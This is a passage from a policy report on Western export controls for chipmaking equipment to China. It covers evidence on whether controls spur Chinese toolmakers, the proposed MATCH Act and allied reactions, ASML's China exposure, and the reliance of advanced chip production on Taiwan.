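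Comparisons between fabs better support the idea that controls create customers for Chinese toolmakers. YMTC has had no new American machines or American servicing since 2022. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company now aims for 70 percent Chinese equipment, twice the national share of installed machines. The memory maker CXMT lost access to American machines in January 2025, and *Innovation under Pressure* describes it as a key incubator for Chinese toolmakers. SMIC, by contrast, does not yet need Chinese lithography machines for the critical layers of 7 nm chips because it bought enough from ASML.

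YMTC is an imperfect test because it began replacing American suppliers before it had to. It also makes flash memory, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, the steps at which Chinese machines are best. Even so, its most advanced products need foreign equipment. A processor fab that lost all its foreign machines would have much more trouble than YMTC.

### Studies of Chinese companies

The most careful evidence that controls can encourage innovation comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods that could have military uses. Officials first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only products from the dropped categories.

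After 2007, the firms that had relied on controlled products imported 89.5 percent less of them from the United States, relative to the other firms, and 55.4 percent less from the world as a whole, so they did not simply switch to other foreign suppliers. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent, so by 2013, when the data end, the extra research had not fully made up for what they had lost.

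Chinese companies that supplied similar goods responded in a more focused way, filing 361 percent more patent applications in the controlled technologies. That was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year, from about 0.02. Liu and colleagues also had to infer who supplied whom from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. When they matched firms more closely on earlier size and growth, the rise in patent applications remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

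Studies of the Entity List disagree about what happens to the companies on it. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) that listed Chinese firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than similar firms, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. Firms that had worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. This is good evidence that losing foreign help can slow a company down.

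*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports the opposite, a rise in innovation at listed firms. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, offer one reason why studies might differ. Some studies measure research spending as a share of a company's assets. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 80, that ratio rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. Hayakawa and Yang looked at the amounts spent between 2015 and 2022 and found no significant increase.

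They also compared firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial with firms whose suppliers could get licences case by case. Research spending did not rise significantly in either group. The more strictly controlled firms received more government subsidies, while the others built up inventories, presumably in case the rules tightened.

The results are more consistent for companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields whose technologies the listed firms use. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that the share prices of Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 percent relative to the market after Washington listed their customers, while those of American suppliers fell 2.93 percent. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Securing Technological Leadership?* that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese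 ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall.

These studies suggest that a Chinese toolmaker gains when Washington restricts SMIC or YMTC, because it is then in that position. But in December 2024 Washington also put nearly every prominent Chinese maker of wafer-processing machines on the Entity List, with AMEC the main exception. Those companies now gain customers but lose foreign help, as in the study by Cao and colleagues. The published studies mostly use data from before that change.

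Patents are also a limited measure, because a company can patent an idea for a machine without being able to build one that works reliably. And a country learns from foreign patents as well as its own. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields, while Chinese applications did not change significantly.

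### When buyers turn to other foreign suppliers

Some of the business that American controls redirected went to suppliers in other countries rather than to Chinese toolmakers. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compared controlled products with others using monthly trade data up to August 2024. They estimate that American measures raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66.2 percent on average, with increases of 65 percent for Japan and 139 percent for the European Union. American equipment exports did not change significantly.

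Some of those exports probably came from American companies. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers sold China 1.6 times as much equipment, by value, as the United States exported there in 2021, and 3.1 times as much in 2024, as the companies made more of their machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Stockpiling also raised the totals. *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* (Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi) found that Japan's equipment exports to China rose even after Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. Even the most detailed trade categories combine restricted and unrestricted models, so the rise does not show that sales of restricted models continued.

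Past experience may understate the effects of a complete ban. Chinese fabs that could no longer buy American machines could often buy Dutch or Japanese ones, which kept orders away from Chinese toolmakers. If the allies all stopped selling, the push towards Chinese machines would be stronger than anything in the data since 2018, and the loss of foreign help would also be greater. The 2007 rule is closer to this case because imports from the whole world fell, but most of the products it covered were much simpler than a lithography machine.

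The controls have cost American companies money, which could shrink the American lead by slowing those companies down. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that American suppliers of listed Chinese firms lost 8.6 percent of their revenue and a combined $130 billion of stock market value. The suppliers cut employment by 6.6 percent but did not significantly cut investment. These suppliers come from many industries. The big makers of chipmaking tools did much better, and their sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found the recent chip controls had no effect on innovation.

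### How long earlier leads lasted

American companies dominated lithography in the 1970s. In 1978 GCA, a Massachusetts company, sold the first commercial stepper, a machine that exposes a wafer one small area at a time. Nikon brought out its own two years later and was outselling GCA by the mid-1980s. GCA closed in 1993. Washington had not tried to keep steppers from Japan, an ally, so export controls neither protected the American lead nor prompted Nikon to challenge it. Nikon had excellent optics, government support and demanding customers among Japan's memory makers, while GCA had a reputation for poor reliability and service. China also has government support and plenty of customers, but it lacks optics companies as good as Nikon was.

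The Japanese lead lasted roughly 15 to 20 years. Philips and another Dutch company, ASM International, set up ASML in 1984, and it became the largest lithography company in about 2002. It bought its lenses from Zeiss, worked closely with chipmakers and moved to immersion early. For most of this period nobody withheld anything from Nikon and Canon, except in EUV. There the American government opposed giving Japanese companies access to research at its national laboratories but allowed ASML to take part. Nikon gave up on EUV about a decade later. Its difficulties had several causes, but the case shows a skilled company failing to make up for the lack of help that its rival received.

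These two cases suggest that a lead in lithography can disappear within 10 to 20 years without any export controls, usually when the technology changes. They are less encouraging for China than they look, because Nikon and ASML could both buy the best parts in the world and sell to the best fabs, while Chinese toolmakers are increasingly unable to do either.

The Soviet Union was in a position more like China's. From 1949, the United States and its allies used a joint committee, CoCom, to restrict exports to communist countries, including chips and chipmaking machines. The Soviet government built a whole city for microelectronics near Moscow, copied American chips and smuggled in Western machines. The country was still years behind when it collapsed in 1991, and four decades of embargo had not produced a competitive Soviet maker of such machines.

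It is hard to say how much of the Soviet Union's failure to develop substitutes was caused by the embargo. Soviet factories had few consumers to sell to and little competition, and central planning gave managers little reason to improve quality. China has a vast electronics industry, engineers with experience at Western companies and hundreds of immersion lithography machines already installed. The Soviet case shows that a state can badly want substitutes for decades without getting them, but it is weaker evidence about a country with China's advantages.

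People who warn against export controls usually cite American rules on satellites. In 1999 Congress had commercial satellites treated as munitions because it feared that American companies were helping China improve its rockets. Exports became slow and uncertain, even to friendly countries. The European manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business is now part of Thales Alenia Space, began to advertise satellites without restricted American parts, and China launched some of them. American manufacturers lost market share over the following decade, but a slump in telecoms after 2000 makes it uncertain how much of the loss the rules caused. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in 2013.

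The satellite case resembles American controls on etching and deposition machines, because in both cases other countries could supply much the same product. It is a poor guide to controls on EUV machines, because only one company makes them and its government supports the ban. Immersion machines are closer to EUV, as long as both the Netherlands and Japan refuse to sell them.

During the Napoleonic Wars, a trade blockade encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industrial development, according to 2018 research by Juhász that Liu and colleagues cite. Spinning machinery was simple enough for local workshops to build and improve, so the case is more relevant to etching and cleaning machines than to lithography.

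### Which effect is stronger, and for which machines

Since about 2023, export controls have probably helped Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines more by bringing them customers than they have hurt them by cutting off foreign help, especially in memory and older chips. China already had competent companies in these fields, and the controls gave fabs a reason to try their products. Packaging machines show that the Chinese share would have risen considerably anyway, so the controls probably brought some of the growth forward, though the evidence isn't good enough to say by how many years.

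The loss of foreign help has mattered more in inspection and lithography. China has been banned from buying any EUV machines since 2019, so a domestic one would have customers waiting, but the Chinese prototype still hasn't made a working chip. The ban may have persuaded Beijing to start a serious EUV programme sooner, and a domestic machine may therefore arrive earlier, but Chinese fabs have gone without EUV for seven years.

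Immersion machines fall between these cases, and ASML's warning deserves the most weight for them. Chinese companies have a working design, and SMIC would have far more reason to help them improve it if it could not buy from ASML. A ban would probably lower China's chip output for the first few years and could bring good Chinese machines a few years sooner. It would help Chinese toolmakers most if it covered finished machines but not lenses, lasers and other parts, because they would gain customers and could still buy foreign parts. CSIS similarly thinks that half measures in general have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

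Better data could settle much of this, especially records of what each Chinese fab bought, by type and model, starting several years before 2018. Researchers could then apply the method Liu and colleagues used for the 2007 rule, comparing chipmaking machines just inside the control limits with similar models just outside. If Chinese substitutes for the banned models gained market share faster, controls probably helped them. It would also help to know where the parts in Chinese machines come from, because a toolmaker that doubles its sales but still uses Japanese components remains easy to cut off.

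If the allies relaxed a control, that would be the clearest test of whether Chinese chipmaking machines can compete without it. The machines would have become good enough if Chinese fabs kept buying them at similar prices and for the same difficult layers. A return to foreign machines would show that those purchases had depended on the ban.

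## What the rules leave open, and whether the allies will close the gaps

The current rules on immersion machines are the kind of half measure that CSIS warns about. ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell one to a Chinese fab, but most Chinese fabs can still get the older NXT:1980i. To change the rules, Washington needs several allies to agree or enough power to overrule them.

### How the rules grew

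The ban on EUV machines began as a single licensing decision. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship one machine to China, then let it lapse in 2019 after American lobbying.

The American rules of October 2022 were much broader. They restricted exports of many machines, and of almost any American product, to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. The rules defined advanced chips as processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nm and below. American toolmakers had to obey at once, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could go on selling.

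In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking machines. They never published it, and each government wrote its own rules at its own pace. *US-China tech rivalry*, an essay from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, attributes the Dutch and Japanese restrictions to pressure from the Biden administration.

| Date | Government | Change | What it left open |
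|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No licence for EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | US | Limits on American machines, parts and staff at advanced fabs | Dutch and Japanese machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment | Sales that officials choose to approve |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | The NXT:1980i and older models |
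| October 2023 | US | Claim of control over the 1980i if bound for an advanced fab | The 1980i for other fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the 1980i | Sales that officials choose to approve |
| December 2024 | US | 140 more listed companies and a wider Foreign Direct Product Rule | Dutch and Japanese machines, which Washington exempted |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment | The 1980i, as before |
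| September 2025 | US | Limits on companies at least half owned by listed ones | Ties other than ownership |

Washington suspended the last of these rules for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

The Dutch rule of September 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, measured when the same part of one machine prints both layers. The NXT:2000i fell just inside this limit and the NXT:1980i, at 1.6 nm, just outside it. The next month the United States claimed control over exports of the 1980i, but only from countries that had no licence requirement of their own. Under American pressure, the Dutch government introduced one a year later, which let Dutch officials, rather than American ones, decide how often to refuse a licence.

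### One machine and two buyers

Suppose that in early 2024 two Chinese companies each wanted to order a 1980i from ASML. SMIC wanted it for a fab that made 7 nm chips, so the American rule covered its order. SwaySure, a memory company in Shenzhen with links to Huawei, was on no restricted list, so if it planned to make ordinary memory chips, ASML could sell it the same machine.

SwaySure was a large ASML customer until Washington put it on the Entity List, more than two years after its founding. A listing can make spare parts and repairs harder to get, but it does not take back the machines a company already has. Investors can also register a new company much faster than officials can investigate one.

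Rules that treat each building separately have a similar weakness. In 2024 SemiAnalysis described a bridge that carries wafers between a restricted SMIC fab in Shanghai and an unrestricted one beside it. An engineer could in principle send a wafer across for exposures that the restricted fab lacked the machines to do.

A countrywide rule would close both gaps, but it would cost the seller more because it would also block sales to fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines.

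### The MATCH Act as its sponsors wrote it

Members of Congress introduced two versions in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both would give allied governments a short time to adopt American limits and then apply those limits to their companies anyway. If the House version had become law on 1 January 2027, the timetable would have been:

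- **By 2 March** (60 days), officials list the chokepoint machines and the Chinese facilities that the law covers.
- **By 1 April** (90 days), they brief Congress on their talks with allies, including possible incentives and the countries holding out.
- **By 31 May** (150 days), they apply the full limits to American exports. They also either certify that every allied supplier has matched them or name those that have not.
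- **By 29 August** (240 days), a waiver runs out. Officials could grant it only once, for at most 90 days, and only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

If an ally missed the deadline, American regulators would claim control over its chokepoint machines and refuse licences to sell them anywhere in China. They could drop the claim once the ally had its own rules, but would have to restore it within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those rules.

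A chokepoint machine is one that China does not make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Both bills put all immersion DUV machines on the list from the start. They also list equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections in stacked chips, cryogenic etching tools and cobalt deposition tools. The House bill applies the limits "regardless of overlay", so ASML could not keep selling a model that misses a threshold by a tenth of a nanometre.

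A second set of limits in both bills applies to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, as well as businesses that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. The House version extends to any facility that one of these companies has ever owned, or that manufactures at its direction, which would cover many of the affiliates and contractors that entity lists miss. Suppliers could send these facilities almost nothing with American content, and nobody could service their machines. Servicing includes installation, repair, software updates, training, remote advice and sharing good maintenance practice.

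The April bills cover Chinese toolmakers, so they are also meant to cut off the foreign components that Shanghai's Aishengna buys for its immersion machines. This would address CSIS's objection to half measures if Japan enforces the limits or Washington can enforce them itself.

The bills use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and also cover foreign products with any controlled American content. They extend to any foreign product containing a chip presumed to have been made with American software or equipment. Since few chips are made without either, the chip provision would cover almost any modern machine, including Nikon's.

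The two versions differ mostly in how hard they push the allies:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge Chinese substitutes | High-volume production of comparable machines | Enough comparable machines for 75 percent of demand in China and other countries of concern |
| Before overriding an ally | Name it as not having matched the limits | Certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security |
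| View of incentives | Officials must assess them | A deal with "positive incentives" is the best path |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate's 75 percent test would leave few machines off the list. Even in etching, one of their strongest fields, Chinese makers received only 37 percent of what Chinese fabs spent in 2025. Purchases are not the same as capacity, but 37 percent is far below 75. Both bills also base the list on the state of Chinese machines when the law takes effect. A machine could therefore stay on the list after China had learned to make it, and the allies would lose sales without denying China much. The House bill's five-year expiry would at least force Congress to reconsider the list.

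The deadlines leave time for stockpiling. The sponsors recognised this risk, and officials granting a waiver would have to report what they had done to prevent it. At its 2026 rate, ASML makes about 53 immersion machines in 150 days and 85 in 240. If half went to China, Chinese fabs would receive between 27 and 43 more before the ban took effect, while Huawei needs fewer than ten to meet its 2026 target for AI dies.

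### The version in the defence bill

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes a version of the MATCH Act. The bill had not become law by 9 December. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), but the Senate would also have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

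Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours a broad ban, told Reuters that the new version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. That sounds narrower than the April lists, though the Centre for European Reform's description, published the day after the text came out, still includes servicing. The April deadlines and definitions therefore reflect what the sponsors wanted but are a poor guide to what ASML would have to obey.

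The measure is much more likely to pass because it is part of the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and it overrode President Trump's veto of the bill in 2020. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), put the chance of defeat at almost nil as long as the measure stays in the bill. The Centre for European Reform thinks the sponsors could lack the votes or Trump could veto the bill. ANP's view looks closer to the truth, because the released text provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have settled their differences.

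Enforcement of the new law is less certain than its passage. The Centre for European Reform says the Trump administration "gut[ted]" enforcement of existing chip controls, and that the new law would harm ASML if the Commerce Department applied it strictly. An administration that wants calm relations with Beijing could write narrow regulations or accept weak allied rules as good enough.

According to McGuire, the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, so American companies would have to give up sales too. Trump had earlier let Nvidia resume some high-end sales there in return for a 25 percent fee, which made it awkward to ask the Dutch to give up sales of older machines. A Blackwell ban would make that request less awkward.

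### The Dutch government and the European Union

The Dutch government has objected to the bill since at least June 2026, when its ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). Its main complaint is about who decides. It calls the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners", and in November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The April texts did not go quite that far, because they exempted existing foreign-owned fabs.

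The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also says existing agreements are enough to address American worries. He planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

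The European Commission supports the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after a meeting of ministers on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at that meeting, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Germany has an interest in protecting Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. Zeiss has warned that the measures could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide.

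Šefčovič also called Europe's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports. He may be right that companies follow the rules, but supporters of the MATCH Act mostly complain about sales that the rules allow, such as those to SwaySure before its listing, because machines sold legally can still end up printing 7 nm chips.

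The Dutch government's record suggests that it will go further than its speeches imply. In 2019, 2023 and 2024 it came under American pressure and then adopted a restriction under its own law. In June 2026 it joined an American chip pact and also lobbied against the MATCH Act. The Centre for European Reform describes Europe as more united and more hawkish towards China than ever, and wants it to reject the bill and offer Washington a deal instead.

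The Dutch government would find it harder to give way this time. Officials negotiated the earlier restrictions quietly, but Jetten has called this bill "extremely unwise" with the French president beside him. If the government now tightened its rules, it would have to explain why the decision was its own.

### Japan and South Korea

The MATCH Act debate has been mostly about ASML, but a ban would depend heavily on Japan. Japan's Nikon sells too few immersion machines to replace ASML quickly, though Chinese fabs would have a strong incentive to help it grow.

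Other Japanese companies matter more in the short run. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern afterwards, and a fab needs one beside each lithography machine. Japanese firms also sell most of the world's advanced photoresist and some of the parts in Aishengna's machines. Japan could therefore do much to slow China by restricting these exports, even if it kept selling lithography machines.

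Those sales are worth a lot to Japan. China provided more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2024, a larger share than ASML now earns there. The government also has to consider Japan's need for Chinese rare earths. Its rules of July 2023 require a licence for 23 kinds of equipment without naming China as the target, so officials can refuse more applications without a new law or a public announcement. Tokyo may prefer to tighten its controls this way because it gives Beijing less to react to, though it also makes the result hard for Washington to check.

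South Korea's position is different because its largest chipmakers own fabs in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants are important to both companies' production and need foreign machines and servicing. In 2025 Washington withdrew the open-ended permission that had let the companies bring in American equipment. It then gave them annual licences for 2026, which are too short for the companies to rely on much when planning a fab over ten years.

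Both April bills exempt foreign-owned fabs that exist when the law takes effect, which would protect existing South Korean plants in China from the countrywide ban but not new ones. The exemption lasts only as long as the foreign company owns and runs the fab. If Samsung sold the Xi'an plant to a Chinese buyer, the machines would stay in China, but foreign companies would no longer be allowed to service them.

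South Korea could also gain from the law. Without foreign machines, the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC would find it harder to expand and take memory sales from Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korean equipment makers would lose Chinese customers, but they are much smaller than the memory companies. Of the allies with large chip industries, South Korea may have the most to gain from strict limits on Chinese chipmakers, as long as its plants keep their exemption and China does not retaliate.

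### What ASML still earns in China

China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 33 percent in 2025 to an expected 20 percent in 2026. Much of that fall came from growth elsewhere. ASML's sales were about €32.7 billion in 2025, so China's share was worth €10.8 billion. If sales in 2026 came to €40 billion, 20 percent would be €8 billion, a drop of only about a quarter even though China's share would have fallen by nearly two-fifths. ASML sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Quell.

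The fall makes a ban easier to afford, because losing a fifth of sales while AI customers are waiting for machines hurts a company less than losing a third in a slump. The fall also leaves the Dutch relying more on the argument about sovereignty.

Replacing the lost orders may still be harder than one would expect from the 20 percent figure. ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, so Chinese customers account for a larger share of its immersion sales than of its total sales. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. If half of that went on immersion machines at $82.5 million each, China would be buying about 55 a year, or more than two-fifths of ASML's output. Other customers would have to buy those as well as the 39 extra machines that ASML plans to build in 2027. They can't replace the servicing revenue at all, because machines in China have to be repaired there.

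Chinese fabs have also stockpiled so many machines that a ban on new sales would now have less effect, which would make the controls depend more on the servicing ban.

### How far American parts reach

Under the usual rule, a foreign machine bound for China comes under American export law only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. Washington cut the threshold to zero in October 2023 for certain immersion machines going to advanced fabs, and the April bills would extend that to all equipment. But Dutch customs officers enforce Dutch law, so Washington needs some way to punish companies that ignore its rules.

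Washington has several ways to put pressure on ASML. The company owns Cymer, whose San Diego factory makes lasers for DUV machines and parts of the EUV light source. It also has American software and measurement businesses, thousands of American employees and large American customers. Within days of the October 2022 rules, ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China. TSMC's response to an earlier rule shows how well such pressure can work on a foreign company. In 2020 Washington extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC, then one of the company's most important suppliers, stopped shipping to Huawei that September because it needed American machines to serve all its other customers.

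A threat to stop Cymer from supplying ASML altogether is not very credible, because ASML could not finish machines for TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and Nvidia would soon struggle to get more chips. A threat to withhold Cymer's components only from machines bound for China is more credible. Both April bills would allow this by letting regulators restrict how a company uses essential American components. ASML would almost certainly obey, because defying the restriction to protect its sales to China, a fifth of the total, would put the other four-fifths at risk.

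American power is weaker over machines already in China. A Dutch engineer with European parts can recalibrate a wafer stage without American help. The laser, whose chamber wears out quickly, does require that help. But Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes the same type of laser and could supply a substitute if Japan let it. A servicing ban that Washington imposed alone would therefore depend more on ASML's fear of punishment and on Japanese cooperation than on any part that only Americans make.

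Using this power would also weaken it, because each use gives ASML and European governments another reason to reduce their dependence on American parts. ASML could follow Europe's satellite makers and do without restricted American parts, by buying more lasers from Gigaphoton or building them in Europe. That would take years, partly because ASML would have to redesign and test some of the most precise machines in the world, so Washington can probably force ASML to comply with its China policy for the next few years.

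### What the allies and China could do in response

A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. It achieved little after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, because most large European companies left Iran to protect their American business. ASML would face the same choice between obeying American rules and risking its American business, with far more at stake.

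A newer EU law lets the Commission restrict trade, investment or public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change European policy. Emmanuel Macron seemed to mean this sort of pressure when he said that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure" (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). But at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the EU's population, would have to agree that coercion had taken place. Five countries supported the Dutch at the November meeting, and others may agree with them, but speaking up for a partner is much less risky than starting a trade dispute with the United States.

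The easiest solution is for the Netherlands to act under its own law, as it did in 2024. The April bills would accept allied rules with "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the Dutch could refuse licences for immersion machines themselves and keep formal control. Washington might offer something in return, such as research money or a promise not to impose further limits without consent. Khan's 2021 proposal to compensate companies for lost profit would fit such a deal, but neither bill provides money for it.

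China can also retaliate against allies that cooperate. In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. ASML is in some ways a more tempting target than Nexperia because it needs Chinese rare earths, but China would risk losing ASML's servicing, which Chinese chipmakers still want. Beijing also gains when the allies quarrel, even if it does nothing. Chen's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Chinese experts who urge other countries to protect their autonomy in technology trade.

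### How to tell whether alignment is holding

Licensing decisions will be a better sign than new laws of whether the allies are closing the gaps. A government can require licences and still approve many sales, as Washington did with SMIC. If the Dutch government turned down most applications for the 1980i, including those from unlisted fabs, the allies would be close to a countrywide ban with or without the MATCH Act. Governments rarely publish such decisions, but ASML reports its sales to China every quarter, and Chinese customs data show the number and average price of imported machines. A lasting fall in both would suggest that the older immersion models were no longer reaching China. A jump in the months before a deadline would suggest stockpiling.

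Nikon's order book is another useful sign, because the company has sold so few immersion machines recently that even ten orders from China would stand out. If those orders came after a Dutch ban, they would show that Japan had left the main gap open. A Japanese decision to stop sales of parts to Aishengna would be good evidence that Japan was willing to close it, because Tokyo would be accepting a cost with no commercial gain for its own companies.

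How the allies handle servicing will show how strictly they are willing to limit China's chip production. They could all agree to end sales that are already shrinking and still let engineers service the several hundred immersion machines in China. That would keep relations among them fairly good and slow the growth of Chinese production, but leave existing capacity in place. If Washington insisted on a servicing ban, and the Dutch invoked EU law against it or ASML began to replace its American lasers, the dispute would already be damaging the cooperation on which the EUV ban also depends.

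## How reliable production is in the United States and allied countries

The United States and its allies could lose most of their advanced chip production within weeks, even if they agreed on every export rule, because so much of it is in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

### How much rests on Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). It now makes some of them in Arizona, but its only working 3 nm and 2 nm fabs are in Taiwan, so production of all Nvidia's newest processors starts there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* adds that 150 Taiwanese suppliers contribute to the servers and other equipment used with those processors.

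Taiwan's share is smaller under wider definitions of "advanced". Semiconductor Digest gives TrendForce's estimates for all processes at 16 or 14 nm and below. OECD's *The chip landscape* covers processors below 20 nm, so it includes older processes at Intel's American fabs. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports a TrendForce forecast for 2030.

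| Source | What it measures | Taiwan | US | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Digest | Share of capacity, 2023 | 68% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| OECD | Million wafers a month, September 2025 | 1.55 | 0.84 | Under 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SemiMedia | Forecast share of capacity, 2030 | 55% | 28% | Not given | Not given |

The fabs that the OECD lists as planned or under construction would raise American capacity, counted in 200-millimetre wafers, from 54 to 72 percent of Taiwan's. TrendForce's figure of 28 percent for the American share of chip manufacturing is more plausible than the half that President Trump expects by 2029. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* also projects 28 percent for chips below 10 nm in 2032.

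TSMC is still expanding mostly in Taiwan. On its October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

Memory production is also concentrated, though mainly in South Korea. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the HBM for American AI chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix manufacture mostly in Korea. A war there would stop the production of AI processors almost as surely as one in Taiwan.

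### What an earthquake, a blockade or a war would stop

Taiwan's chipmakers are well prepared for earthquakes. In April 2024 the strongest earthquake in 25 years hit the island, and TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours. Bean and Kuehn note in *Building Resilient Supply Chains* that it did little damage. A stronger earthquake closer to the fabs could stop them for weeks. The effects would last longer than the stoppage, because wafers caught in the middle of a step are often ruined and replacements take three months or more to go through an advanced process.

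A blockade of Taiwan could stop its fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than 90 percent of its energy. It generates close to half of its electricity from natural gas, and its gas tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. The government could burn more coal and cut power to other users to keep TSMC running, since the company uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity. That might keep the fabs open for some weeks longer, but they would also run short of Japanese chemicals. Finished chips leave by air, so closing the airspace would stop deliveries at once.

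In a war over Taiwan, TSMC's fabs there would probably stop almost immediately, and China could not simply take them over. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

If TSMC's output in Taiwan were lost, server makers would have only the chips that had already left the island, probably enough for a month or two. Bean and Kuehn estimate that the loss would cost the United States 5 to 10 percent of GDP, more than the 2008 financial crisis did.

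Other fabs could not quickly replace much of this production. In the OECD's data, almost all the fabs that make advanced processors make nothing else, and most memory fabs make only memory. Moving a design from TSMC to Samsung or Intel means redesigning much of it, which typically takes more than a year. New fabs take two to four years to build, according to CNAS, and they would also need EUV machines. If the lost fabs held 150 of these, ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its 2026 capacity of about 65 a year, even if it sold none to anyone else.

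### The factories outside Taiwan

TSMC has the largest programme. It plans to spend $265 billion on 12 fabs and packaging plants in the United States, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Construction is scheduled to continue past 2030. The table shows the situation in late 2026. Its Arizona dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and TSMC's earnings call.

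| Factory | Process | Status in late 2026 | What it still needs from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 | Process research, packaging for AI chips |
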